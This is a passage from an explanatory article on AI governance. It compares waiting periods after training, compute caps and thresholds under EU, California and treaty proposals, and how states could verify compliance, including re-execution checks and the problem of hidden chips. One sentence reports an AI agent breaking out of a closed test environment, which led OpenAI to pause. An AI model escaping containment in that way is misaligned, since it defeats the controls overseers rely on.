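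Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all such developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these waiting periods if companies kept to them throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
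|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone moves further, probably because several generations of models would each have to wait. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. They still suggest that restricting what a company does with a new model delays progress more than starting one training run late. Lifland would go further and cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would slow the search for better methods, which a pre-training limit does not affect.

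OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. It says the pause had "a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so both companies want rules that bind everyone. Amodei would let the government block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, which would in effect be a cap set case by case. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects bitter arguments over its use, because the science of assessing such risks is so immature.

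### A fixed number when methods improve

If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a little more slowly than in Pilz and colleagues' examples, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That is more than the estimate for GPT-4. To hold capability steady, Scher and colleagues' cap would have to fall over those three years from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than EngGPT2 used.

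Some of this progress may already have happened. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with a $0.5 million training run. Assuming $4 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that run used around 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the proposed cap. A cap meant to keep AI below the level of late 2025 might therefore allow a model as strong as a leading open-weight one from 2026.

Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty's members could lower the limits at any time, and that the restrictions on research would slow improvements in algorithms. The plan needs these restrictions, but they are its hardest part to enforce, because a few people with a small number of chips can work on algorithms and send the results by email. The restrictions might still work against large companies, whose staff could report violations.

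The European threshold of 10²⁵ is only a presumption. The Commission can change it without a new law, and it can place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category if the model is as capable as the leading ones. It can also exempt a weaker model above the threshold. Inkling used about a ninetieth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, so Thinking Machines could reasonably argue that it is not among the most advanced models. This flexibility makes the European threshold much more durable than a fixed cap, as long as 36 people can keep up with the decisions.

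California tried another solution in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. As Hyperdimensional explains, later versions covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs, so the effective compute threshold would have risen as chips got cheaper. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If chips continue to deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, the same sum would buy about 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years. The cost condition would have protected small companies, but it would also have exempted models trained with Magic's cheap methods, however capable they became.

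### Small developers and efficient models

A low cap burdens people who pose little danger. Under the treaty, a university group would need official approval for any training run costing more than about $14,000, and it could not repeat Marin's work at full scale. Researchers could not study how a model of that size learns, which matters for safety research too.

Supporters can answer that approval could be quick for a group that trains at a public computing centre, where officials already know what the machines are doing. Scher and colleagues also say that better controls inside chips would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. These measures would help with runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would not help Marin. In Marin's case, whether people accept the loss of a few open models depends on how likely they think superintelligence is to kill everyone.

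Dean Ball fears that strict control would work like the war on drugs and push AI development out of sight. This seems more likely with a cap at $1.4 million than with a threshold above $100 million. Thousands of organisations can afford to spend $1.4 million, and a few of them might try to hide a run. A company able to spend more than $100 million has offices, shareholders and a reputation to lose.

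A high threshold, by contrast, can miss capable models. California and New York would impose no duties on a developer that matched a leading model with a fiftieth of the compute. The usual defense of a high threshold is that new dangers will appear first at the companies with the most compute, so it makes sense to start with them. That is a reasonable argument for requiring safety plans and incident reports, which are meant to reveal what the largest developers are doing, but a poor one for relying on a 10²⁶ cap to stop a particular capability from spreading.

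### Whether states could check on one another

Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if China is determined to race.

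Any such deal would depend on whether each side could tell if the other was cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some inside the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some based on the people who work there. They include devices that record network traffic, sensors that estimate computation from physical signals, whistleblower programmes and rerunning parts of a workload.

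In re-execution, a data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces to see if they get the same result. If 5% of the pieces are false and the inspectors repeat 60 of them, the chance of missing every false one is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the run, so inspectors can verify even a very large one with fairly little work. The method requires exact records and calculations that give the same result when repeated. It also works only on chips that inspectors know about.

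Hidden chips are the bigger problem for a low cap. The next table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each amount of compute in a year at 40% utilisation, and compares this with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, though many more are running today.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed for a one-year run | Share of the 2025 stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 1 in 200,000 |
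| 10²⁵ | 790 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 1 in 200 |

Inspectors would have to account for almost every chip in the world to be sure that nobody was breaking a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten servers with eight H100s each, in ten different cities, could complete a run of that size in a year, and no site would exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 such servers in 2024. Epoch AI concludes more generally that, because of decentralised projects, regulators who rely on finding large data centres can't control models below a certain size.

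Scher and colleagues would reply that their treaty relies on more than data centres, because intelligence agencies, sales records, electricity use and informants would all help to find missing chips. A hidden group would also have to work without recent research or outside help, and a secret run just above the cap would be far smaller than those the leading companies do now. The treaty could therefore miss a few such runs and still prevent the much larger ones its designers fear most, though better methods could make the small runs dangerous too.

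States that do not trust each other could begin with a cap they can check. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would hold the largest runs near their present size, and a state that cheated would have to hide about 79,000 H100s and more than 100 megawatts of power for a year. The cap would not affect Marin, Covenant AI or any university. The parties could lower it as their inspectors found more of the world's chips, much as Scher and colleagues suggest phasing in their own treaty.
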